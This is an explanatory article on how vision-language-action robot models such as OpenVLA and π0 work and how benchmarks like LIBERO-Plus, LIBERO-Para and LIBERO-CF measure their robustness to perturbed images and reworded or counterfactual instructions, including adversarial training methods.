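# Robustness of vision-language-action models to perturbed images and instructions, and training that treats the two separately

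## What are vision-language-action models, and what does it mean to perturb them?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", to robot actions. Developers start with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures after training on images and text from the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots performing tasks. These models perform many household-style tasks reliably as long as the images and wording resemble the training data. Perturbing these inputs, for example by blurring the image or garbling the instruction, may cause the robot to fail a task it otherwise completes.

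A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct action unchanged. Several training methods aim to make VLA models withstand perturbations. Some of them handle images and instructions separately and are usually called "decoupled", but their procedures are quite different, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

### From a camera frame to a movement

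OpenVLA is a convenient example because its code and weights are public and, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), many later systems build on it. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

At each control step, OpenVLA receives one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and an instruction. Its image encoder consists of two pretrained networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, which each divide the image into patches and turn every patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. SigLIP contributes more information about what the objects are, while DINOv2 contributes more about where they are. OpenVLA joins the two embeddings for each patch, and a small two-layer network called the projector converts the 256 joined embeddings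 into the format in which the language model, Llama 2, takes in words. The instruction is split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and placed in the same input sequence as the converted embeddings. Llama 2 processes the whole sequence and outputs seven tokens one after another: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it.

Those seven tokens stand for quantities of movement, not text. OpenVLA's developers divided the usual range of each quantity (from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data) into 256 equal bins and overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, one per bin. The training loss counts only these action tokens and is high when the network gives a low probability to the demonstrated movement.

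Two features of this design matter for robustness. First, the same Llama 2 weights process image patches and words in one sequence, so training on garbled instructions can also change how the model handles images. Second, the model has no memory of earlier steps. It receives only the current image and the instruction at each step, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes.

The robot then moves, and the next camera frame shows the result. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as $s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid s_t, A_t)$, where the next state $s_{t+1}$ depends on the present state $s_t$ and the action $A_t$. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph it receives, but a robot that moves its gripper two centimetres too far to the left sees that error in the next frame and has to act from there. OpenVLA repeats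 this loop about six times a second on a consumer graphics card.

### Two other ways of producing the action

OpenVLA produces six actions a second, which is too slow for many robots. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) keeps OpenVLA's encoder and language model but changes how the model produces actions. The new version, OpenVLA-OFT, receives empty placeholders for a chunk of eight successive actions and fills them all in a single pass, whereas OpenVLA needs one pass per token. A small extra network converts the language model's output into continuous values instead of bins, and training minimizes the average absolute difference between these values and the demonstrated ones.

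The average success rate on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.5% to 97.1%. The action output accounts for only part of that gain, because the 97.1% model also receives an image from a camera on the robot's wrist and a reading of the robot's own state. With the single outside camera, the success rate is 95.3%.

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, differs more. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and added an "action expert", a second set of about 300 million weights that handles the robot's joint angles and its actions. Images and instruction pass through PaliGemma's weights, and the two sets exchange information only in the attention layers, where the network relates positions in the sequence to one another.

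The action expert works by flow matching. It starts with random noise of the same size as its output, a chunk of fifty future actions. Given the noise, the images and the instruction, the network computes a direction in which to shift every number. The model takes a small step in that direction and recomputes it, and after ten steps the noise has become a movement. To train the network, Black and colleagues blend a demonstrated chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ into $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and penalise the squared difference between the network's output and $A - \epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. (They print this target with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their rule for generating actions.) Different starting noise can lead to different movements for the same images, which is useful when a task has more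 than one good solution.

The two later models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, carry out several actions before taking in a new image. OpenVLA-OFT carries out all eight actions in a chunk, and π0, on its developers' robots, carries out 16 or 25 of its fifty, which takes 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively. In principle, this means fewer perturbed images reach the model, but each one affects a longer stretch of movement.

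*OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) still describes recent VLA models as a vision-language backbone with an action head that outputs either discrete tokens or continuous values generated by diffusion or flow matching. Most backbones now have 2 to 4 billion parameters.

### LIBERO and the task success rate

Most of the evidence on robustness training comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots learn one task after another, and provided 50 human demonstrations for each of its 130 tasks. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

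- **Spatial.** Every task is to put a bowl on a plate. The scene holds two identical bowls, and only their location tells them apart.
- **Object.** Every task is to pick up and place an object, a different one each time.
- **Goal.** The objects and their arrangement stay the same, and the tasks differ only in what the robot should do with them. The opening picture therefore cannot identify the task, and the model needs the instruction.
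- **Long.** The tasks take longer and combine varied objects and skills.

Each task has a goal made up of conditions such as On(A, B) or Open(X), and the simulator counts an attempt as a success once all of them hold. The task success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, with no partial credit for near misses such as placing a bowl beside the plate instead of on it.

On unperturbed inputs, the better models can score close to 100%. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, π0 reaches 98.8% on Object, OpenVLA-OFT 98.4% and OpenVLA 88.4%. The scores differ more on Long, at 85.2%, 94.5% and 53.7% respectively. These scores are for familiar tasks, because researchers fine-tune the models on demonstrations of the same tasks they test.

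Small differences in success rate also call for caution. Kim and colleagues ran 500 attempts per suite for their own models. If the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points at a success rate of 95%, and more than four at a rate of 50%. A robustness method's gain of one or two points on a single suite may therefore be due to chance.

### Which changes call for the same action?

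Perturbations can be corruptions or optimised attacks. A corruption follows a fixed recipe, such as adding noise, blurring the image or swapping letters, regardless of the model being tested. One corruption in *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for example, replaces 5, 15 or 30% of an instruction's characters with look-alikes from other alphabets. An optimised attack is found by searching for a change that makes one particular model fail, often using the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error. Success under random noise therefore gives little assurance that a model will withstand an attack of the same size, because random noise is unlikely to produce the worst-case change that the attack searches for.

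*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters LIBERO scenes along seven factors, but only the alterations that leave the task unchanged are perturbations by the definition used here. Different lighting, a new table texture, image noise, a moved camera or a reworded instruction does not change the correct arm movement. A displaced target object or a different starting pose for the arm does, so a model that fails in those cases has failed to adapt rather than been misled by noise.

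The same distinction applies to instructions. Making a request for the alphabet soup longer and wordier doesn't change the task. Fei and colleagues also changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene, and changed the goal to match. This is a counterfactual instruction, which asks for a different but feasible task in a scene familiar from training, so the model should act differently. A model that ignored its instructions would perform just as well after rewording but fail every counterfactual instruction, so stable performance under rewording doesn't by itself show that a model understands language.

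Benchmarks do not always separate perturbations that preserve the correct action from those that change it. Xie and colleagues count 28 perturbation types, 12 of text and 16 of images. One family injects extra commands into the instruction, which they acknowledge can "alter task semantics". Another, "semantic drift", introduces small inconsistencies into descriptions of places and objects. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, where two identical bowls differ only in position, a wrong word about position can turn the instruction into a description of the other bowl. Continuing with the original task is then correct only if we assume that the robot should distrust its instruction. The problem is milder for images. A patch that covers the target object leaves the correct action unchanged, but may remove the information needed to find the object.

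### Training against the worst case

The standard defence against optimised attacks is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a contest between a minimisation and a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct output, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of training examples. $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that shift each pixel by at most a small amount. For a VLA model, $x$ would be the image and instruction, and $y$ the demonstrated action. The inner maximisation is the optimised attack, and the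 outer minimisation trains the network on the changed inputs that the attack produces.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, but projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution. It repeatedly moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls the result back inside $\mathcal{S}$ if it falls outside. One cannot add a small number to a word, so for instructions $\mathcal{S}$ has to be a list of permitted edits.

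A variant that needs less computation replaces the maximum with an average over randomly drawn corruptions. Xie and colleagues use it when they train on perturbed inputs. It prepares the network for the corruptions that random sampling typically produces, but doesn't search for the most harmful ones.

Adversarial training in this form shows the network only perturbed inputs, and clean performance can suffer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant called TRADES that gives clean inputs a term of their own. For a classifier with two classes it reads:

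$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) \;+\; \max_{X'\in\mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}$$

Here $X$ is a clean input and $Y$ is its label, either $+1$ or $-1$. The sign of the classifier's score $f(X)$ is its answer. The set $\mathbb{B}(X,\varepsilon)$ contains every input $X'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $X$, and $\phi$ is a penalty that shrinks as its argument grows. The first term penalises wrong answers on the clean input. The second penalises differences between the answers on the clean and perturbed inputs, regardless of the label. A larger value of the positive number $\lambda$ favours clean accuracy over this consistency.

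For more than two classes, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, as the second term and multiplies it by a weight $\beta$. Unlike with the earlier weight, a larger $\beta$ favours robustness. Guo and colleagues apply the idea to VLA models in RobustVLA, a method that trains on clean and perturbed inputs together.

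Zhang and colleagues give an example in which making a classifier more robust reduces its accuracy on clean inputs. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into strips of width $\varepsilon$ and label them alternately positive and negative. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker who may move any point by $\varepsilon$ can always push it into a neighbouring strip and flip the answer. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attacker can make it worse. However, the attacker in this example moves the point to where the other label is correct, which would not count as a perturbation in the sense used here. The example therefore doesn't show whether robustness to blur or typing errors must reduce a robot's performance on clean inputs, and only measurement can settle that.

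### Three things "separate" can mean

Joint training uses clean inputs and all kinds of perturbed inputs in a single stage. The alternatives split the training into separate stages, by part of the network, or by the path from input to action.

Separation by stage trains the same network on different input distributions one after another. STRONG-VLA does this by training on perturbed text, then on perturbed images, then on clean data, with the same loss throughout. It does not split the network into separate image and language pathways, although the word "decoupled" in its title could suggest that it does.

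Separation by component means training one part of the network to be robust while the others stay fixed. For example, one could train OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same embeddings for a noisy picture as for a clean one, and leave Llama 2 unchanged. The choice of which parts to freeze affects performance even without perturbations. OpenVLA's developers had to fine-tune the image encoder to get good robot performance, although vision-language models usually perform better when it is frozen. They suspected that the pretrained encoder missed fine spatial detail. A robust encoder for a robot must therefore ignore noise while keeping that detail.

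Separation by route treats the path from image to action differently from the path from instruction to action. In an example from outside the robustness literature, Kim and colleagues worked with a two-armed robot with three cameras, whose model tended to act on incidental visual cues and neglect the instruction. They added an extra path to make the model follow the instruction, not to protect it from noise. They averaged the instruction's embeddings, computed two lists of numbers from the average, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight above), and used them inside the image encoder to rescale and shift the image features $F$ to $(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The instruction then affects the action through the image features as well as through its own tokens. Without this path, the robot went for the object named in the instruction in 33% of attempts,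 no better than picking at random among three objects. The path has a possible drawback under perturbation, because a garbled instruction now alters the image features too.

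## Why does a changed image or instruction make the robot fail?

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues tested ten models on LIBERO tasks, changing one factor at a time. Moving the outside camera lowered success rates by an average of 62 percentage points, while rewording the instruction lowered them by only 25. Other experiments indicate that many of the models barely use the instruction when the image already shows which task to perform, so the smaller drop may not mean that they understand language well.

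### Ten models under seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues took 40 LIBERO tasks and generated 500 variants per suite for each of seven kinds of change, 14,000 in all:

- Camera: the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, circles the scene or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Starting pose: the arm begins with different joint angles.
- Noise: the image suffers motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass.
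- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object shifts or turns.
- Lighting: the light changes in colour, direction, highlights or shadows.
- Rewording: a language model rewrites the instruction.
- Background: walls, floor or tabletop get new textures.

Four of the ten models are OpenVLA-OFT or variants of it: the standard model, a version without the wrist camera, a version trained on all four suites at once, and RIPT-VLA, which adds reinforcement learning. π0-fast is a variant of π0 that outputs compressed action tokens. Nora, WorldVLA and UniVLA come from other groups. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last row averages the losses over the ten models.

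| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Lighting | Rewording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
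| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 31.0 | 67.0 | 50.5 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 90.4 |
| Average loss (points) | | 62.1 | 60.1 | 39.8 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 25.3 | 23.1 |

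Camera changes reduce success rates the most. OpenVLA falls from 76.5% to 1.1%, and UniVLA from 95.2% to 4.3%. This is probably because the models learn where to move the arm from where things appear in the image, a relation that holds only while the camera stays in place. In the failed attempts that Fei and colleagues show, the arm reaches for a spot near the target and misses it. The camera may double its distance from the scene or swing far around it, so their description of the changes as "modest" is debatable.

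The wrist camera seems to help. LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, so the wrist view stays familiar, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 59.7% of attempts with the wrist camera but 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view completely, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts, whereas blacking out both views brought success close to zero. But a wrist camera doesn't always prevent failure, since π0 also takes in several camera images and its success rate falls to 15.8%.

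Losses from a new starting pose are almost as large, but a new pose also changes the correct movement. The layout column mixes changes that alter the correct movement with changes that don't. Five of the models lost little when Fei and colleagues added objects to the table, but success dropped much further when they moved the target. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually is.

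Rewording the instruction lowers the models' success rates by 14.0 to 49.7 points. OpenVLA has the largest drop, losing about two thirds of its successes. The average drop of 25.3 points is the second smallest in the table, but it includes four entries for OpenVLA-OFT and its close relatives, all of which lose less than average.

For the released benchmark, Fei and colleagues removed variants that all or most of the models had solved, leaving 10,030. Scores on this set are therefore not estimates of how often a randomly chosen disturbance causes failure. The best of the ten models, OpenVLA-OFT, scores 69.6%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.03% for a newer model, ABot-M0, which has a 4-billion-parameter backbone and was not trained on the LIBERO-Plus variants. On the reworded instructions alone, ABot-M0 scores 83.86%. Both scores are well below its 96.75% on the original LIBERO tasks.

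### How a small error grows

A blurred image may shift the next action by only a few millimetres, which alone would rarely ruin a task. But the model has to continue from wherever that action leaves the arm. Imitation training covers the states that the demonstrators passed through. Once the robot drifts away from them, it has no examples of what to do, so its next action is more likely to be wrong as well.

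A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability $p$ of an error that takes the robot off the demonstrated paths, and that it never recovers. The chance of still being on a demonstrated path after $T$ steps is $(1-p)^T$. The expected number of steps spent off the path is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-(1-p)^t\Big)\;\le\; p\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

so for small $p$ it grows roughly with the square of the task's length. With $p=0.001$ and $T=200$, the robot spends about 19 steps off the path on average. If it could undo every error at the next step, the average would be 0.2. A perturbation that raises $p$ to 0.005 lowers the chance of staying on the path throughout from 82% to 37%.

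Real models fall somewhere between never recovering and always recovering. Recovery is hard to learn from the training data because demonstrations of the same task look alike. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *LIBERO-Para* that the demonstrations for LIBERO's Goal suite follow a nearly fixed path. The starting-pose results also fit this account. Even with clean images and an unchanged instruction, the models lose 60 points on average because the arm starts somewhere unfamiliar.

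Some models, however, can correct moderate deviations. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, the successor to π0, after moving the target object by 10 centimetres. The arm moved to the object's new position, at least approximately, in 25 of 30 attempts. Such corrections depend on accurate images. A moved camera shifts every frame in a similar way, so the errors can keep pushing the arm in the same direction, whereas random noise that changes with each frame may partly cancel out.

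All of this evidence is indirect. A robot that starts in an unfamiliar pose has not drifted there through its own errors. None of these experiments measures how much of the drop in performance comes from the first wrong action and how much from its consequences. One could measure this by perturbing the first few frames, then restoring clean images and counting how often the robot recovers.

### Rewording when only the instruction identifies the task

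Kim, Kim and colleagues studied language in isolation. Their benchmark, LIBERO-Para, uses only the Goal suite, where the image does not show which task to perform, so a model can identify the task only by understanding the instruction.

One study kept the scenes the same and changed only how the instructions described the object and the action. For the object, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cooktop" or "turn on the gas stove". For the action, the instruction used a different verb, a different sentence structure or an indirect form such as "Could you turn on the stove?" or "The stove is still off". Combining these changes gave 43 types of paraphrase and 4,092 instructions, which were generated with one language model prompt and filtered with another. Fifteen people judged a sample of 205, and a majority agreed that 204 called for the same behaviour as the original instruction. At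 least 12 of the 15 agreed on 183. Most of the disagreement concerned indirect forms, because it is not obvious that a remark about the stove is a request.

None of the seven model configurations was trained on the paraphrases. The table gives success rates in percent, followed by the share of failures in which the arm's path clearly differed from that of successful attempts.

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrased | Loss (points) | Failures on a different path (%) |
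|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 92.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 91.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 90.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal only | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 95.5 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 86.3 |
| π0.5, only the action expert fine-tuned | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 79.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 92.2 |

When an instruction is paraphrased, changing the object's name causes most of the drop in success. OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal succeeds in 90.0% of attempts when the paraphrase keeps the object's name and in 41.7% when a synonym replaces it. Across the seven configurations, this gap ranges from 19.8 to 51.0 points. Indirect requests also lower average success, from 82.7% with the original action wording to around 48% with questions and hints. The worst combination, a synonym inside a hint, lowers success to 30.4%.

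The training data may explain why paraphrased instructions make the robot fail. Each object in the Goal suite has only one name, so a model can learn to react to the word "stove" without connecting it to a broader idea of a cooker. Training OpenVLA-OFT on all four suites, with four times as many tasks, hardly changed how much success it lost on paraphrased instructions. Keeping π0.5's vision-language part frozen lowered success on both the original and the paraphrased instructions, even though freezing might be expected to preserve the model's knowledge of synonyms.

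Plain success rates treat "carefully turn on the stove" and "Is the range hot yet?" as equally difficult. Kim, Kim and colleagues therefore weight each success by how far the paraphrase is from the original. They measure the distance as

$$PD = 1-\big(\alpha S_K+(1-\alpha)S_T\big),\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

$S_K$ uses word embeddings to match each content word of the original instruction to its closest counterpart in the paraphrase, then averages the similarities. $S_T$ compares grammar by counting the edits needed to turn one sentence's parse tree into the other's, relative to the size of both trees. A success scores $PD$ and a failure scores zero. The published scores of 32 to 69 are too high to be plain averages of these values, so they must be shares of the attainable total. VLA-Adapter drops from 46.3 to 36.1 under this scoring and π0.5 only from 71.4 to 65.4, which suggests that VLA-Adapter's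 successes came mainly from the easier paraphrases.

Kim, Kim and colleagues averaged the successful paths for each task and measured how far each failed path was from that average, after aligning the two in time. They classed a failure as an execution failure if its path was no farther from the average than the farthest successful path, and as a planning failure otherwise. By this measure, 79.5 to 95.5% of failures were planning failures, in which the arm usually went somewhere else instead of mishandling the right object.

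Distance alone cannot show what the model was trying to do, since an arm that drifts far enough also crosses the threshold. But accumulated motor error is unlikely to explain most of these failures, because the images in LIBERO-Para are undisturbed and the same models complete the same tasks almost every time when the wording is familiar.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about language

OpenVLA-OFT loses 15.6 points when instructions are reworded in LIBERO-Plus and about twice as many in LIBERO-Para. Much of this difference comes from the choice of tasks. LIBERO-Plus averages over four suites, and in some of them a model can infer the task from the image alone. The Object suite, for example, varies the objects but keeps the layout fixed (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026), so a model can learn to tell from the set of visible objects which one to fetch.

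The breakdown by suite in LIBERO-Plus supports this. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 99.0% of reworded tasks on Object but only 53.2% on Goal, and seven of the ten models do worst on Goal. OpenVLA-OFT's 53.2% is lower than its 64.7% in LIBERO-Para, possibly because LIBERO-Plus removed easy variants. The two benchmarks therefore give broadly similar results on Goal, the suite where the robot cannot do without the instruction.

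The kind of rewording matters as well. Some LIBERO-Plus rewrites only add a phrase to the original sentence, as in "before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove", while 52% of the instructions in LIBERO-Para replace an object's name with a synonym. When Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on the Goal suite with paraphrases from another benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, success fell only from 96.4% to 94.6%. On the same suite, LIBERO-Para's paraphrases lowered π0.5's success by 26.2 points.

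Fei and colleagues thought it unlikely that OpenVLA-OFT simply matches keywords, because rewrites that replaced the keywords hardly hurt its performance. Kim, Kim and colleagues thought that models do match surface words. Both can be right, since a model may depend heavily on keywords when it can't identify the task from the picture but doesn't need them when it can.

Model rankings also depend on the test. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluated several newer models on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para without adapting them to either. Success rates on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51.16% to 82.24%. The model with the best LIBERO-Plus average, 85.31%, came fourth on LIBERO-Para, and the leader on LIBERO-Para came third on LIBERO-Plus. Some of this mismatch is expected because most of LIBERO-Plus concerns images. But even a language-only score depends on who wrote the paraphrases and for which tasks, so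 a claim that a model is "robust to language" means little without those details.

### When stable performance is a fault

Rewording the instruction cannot hurt a model that never uses it. To test whether models use the instruction, Fei and colleagues left it blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object hardly changed.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three models and published the success rates for each suite. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.2% of attempts on Object, compared with 98.4% with one, and in 83.2% on Spatial and 85.0% on Long. On Goal, its success rate fell to 10.0%, which is what a robot would score by performing the same one of the ten tasks every time. Fei and colleagues had reported a significant loss only on Long. That is hard to reconcile with the design of the Goal suite, so the figures from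 Fang and colleagues are more plausible.

Without instructions, π0.5 averaged 51.7% over the four suites, while π0 averaged 18.5%. The lower score does not necessarily mean that π0 understands language better, because a blank instruction is an unfamiliar input and may disrupt its behavior in other ways.

Counterfactual instructions avoid this problem because they are still sensible requests. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object on the Object suite, success dropped almost to zero. When asked for the butter, for example, the robot fetched the alphabet soup, as it had learned to do in that scene.

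Fang and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. Its instructions involve different targets, longer sequences, objects that previously served as background, or objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The benchmark measures grounding, which is the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and success, which requires completing the task. They also recorded how often the robot carried out the original training task instead.

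| Model | Touches the requested object (%) | Completes the requested task (%) | Completes the training task instead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

In LIBERO-Plus, rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 15.6 points and π0's by 33.2, yet OpenVLA-OFT is by far the worst of the three models at following a new request. It held up better under rewording at least partly because it disregards the instruction.

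Fang and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, an image $o$ and an instruction $l$,

$$P(a\mid o,l)\;\propto\;P(a\mid o)\,P(l\mid a,o).$$

$P(a\mid o)$ is how likely the action is given the image alone, and $P(l\mid a,o)$ is how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose nearly all demonstrations in a scene show the robot fetching soup, so the image alone favours soup over butter by 99 to 1. Butter then becomes the more likely choice only if the instruction favours it by more than 99 to 1. Training does little to teach the model such a strong response to words, because the image alone is enough to predict the task in nearly all of that scene's demonstrations.

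If the familiar object attracts the arm, removing it should help. Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from the scenes in one part of LIBERO-CF and kept the counterfactual instructions the same. Averaged over the three models, grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. OpenVLA-OFT gained the most in relative terms, with grounding up from 6.8% to 31.9%.

This is good evidence that the familiar object draws the arm away from the requested one, but the size of the effect is less certain. A scene with fewer objects is also easier, because even an arm that reached at random would touch the right object more often. More than a third of attempts still failed to reach the requested object, so the distraction isn't the only problem.

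The same failure occurs on a physical robot. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and the middle one was the usual target. The robot touched the correct cup in only 2 of 10 attempts when asked for the left one, and 3 of 10 when asked for the right one. Fang and colleagues then amplified the instruction's influence on the action, one of several remedies that change how the model turns the image and instruction into movement.

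### How an instruction can select the wrong memorised task

A model that ignores language would keep doing the original task whatever the instruction. Chen and colleagues found that models often do this, but not always. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the wording, the appearance of objects, their positions or the requested task. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites, with 500 attempts per suite for each kind of change.

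| Model | Unchanged | Reworded | New object appearance | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 87.0 | 27.1 | 25.6 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 77.4 | 0.9 | 20.2 |

Both models do well when the old movement still works and poorly when they need a different one. Averaging π0.5's results over all four changes would give about 59%, which would hide this difference.

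Chen and colleagues watched what π0.5 did in 381 attempts under targeted changes to the scene or the instruction. In 52% it carried out the original task, and in 15% it carried out a different task from its training data. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved without any recognisable plan in only 4%. A few attempts combined parts of different tasks. A second person independently labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed in about 91% of them on whether the robot had followed a familiar behaviour. The exact shares depend on which changes the researchers included, but the rarity of aimless movement fits the finding in LIBERO-Para that failed attempts tend to go somewhere else entirely.

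The robot's switches to another training task show that it did respond to the instruction. Of the 59 switches, 44 occurred on Goal. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 carried out another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 attempts. On Long, it usually stayed with the original task. This difference helps reconcile their account with that of Fang and colleagues, because the robot can choose a task from the picture alone when each scene belongs to one training task, but needs the instruction when ten tasks share a scene. In both cases, it may choose from the tasks it has practised even if asked for something else.

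The robot can adjust the chosen movement to what it sees, rather than repeating it exactly. In nine attempts, Chen and colleagues left the instruction unchanged, put a different object in the target's usual place and shifted it by 10 centimetres. The arm adjusted to the shift every time and picked up the wrong object. It could track the object by sight but had selected it by the target's usual position.

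Chen and colleagues also checked whether values inside the network reflected which task the robot chose. The action expert in π0.5 reads stored values that the vision-language part computes from the image and the instruction. For 45 attempts in which the robot had switched to another training task, they combined the original image with each of the ten training instructions and compared the resulting values with those of the changed instruction. The closest match was the task the robot had carried out in 34 cases, compared with four or five expected from guessing and 22 from comparing only the words of the instructions.

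A further test replaced the stored values throughout each attempt with values computed for a different task. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. The stored values therefore help determine where the arm goes. The replacement values also contained an old picture of the scene, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the instruction.

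The training objective does not rule out such behaviour. Let $k(\ell)$ be the training instruction that is closest to the current instruction $\ell$. A model could look up the movement for $k(\ell)$ and make small visual corrections, or it could work out from the scene $s$ what the words refer to. For models trained by flow matching, the best possible output at a noisy action $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$ is an average over the demonstrations. If every training instruction comes with one narrow family of movements, then

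$$\mathbb{E}[A-\epsilon\mid A^\tau,\tau,s,\ell]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[A-\epsilon\mid A^\tau,\tau,k(\ell)].$$

Both strategies then have nearly the same training loss, so the demonstrations alone give no reason to prefer the one that would still work in a rearranged scene.

More demonstrations of the same kind should therefore help little, and Chen and colleagues' results agree. When they increased the share of the LIBERO data used for training from 25% to 100%, success with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on unchanged tasks. They also trained a physical arm on 400 demonstrations in one layout, and it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials at unseen positions. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts that required different movements for the same instruction, it succeeded in 30 of 40. This supports their explanation, although more varied scenes may also help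 for other reasons.

### Tests need cases where the action should change

A robustness test made up only of perturbations rewards a model for doing the same thing every time. It also needs cases in which the same thing would be wrong, for images as well as for instructions:

| Input | The action should stay the same | The action should change |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Noise, new lighting or textures, a moved camera, extra objects | A displaced target, swapped objects |
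| Instruction | A synonym, a longer or more polite request | A different object or destination in the same scene |

The two columns need separate scores, because 100% for synonyms and zero for different objects would average 50% and look like moderate robustness.

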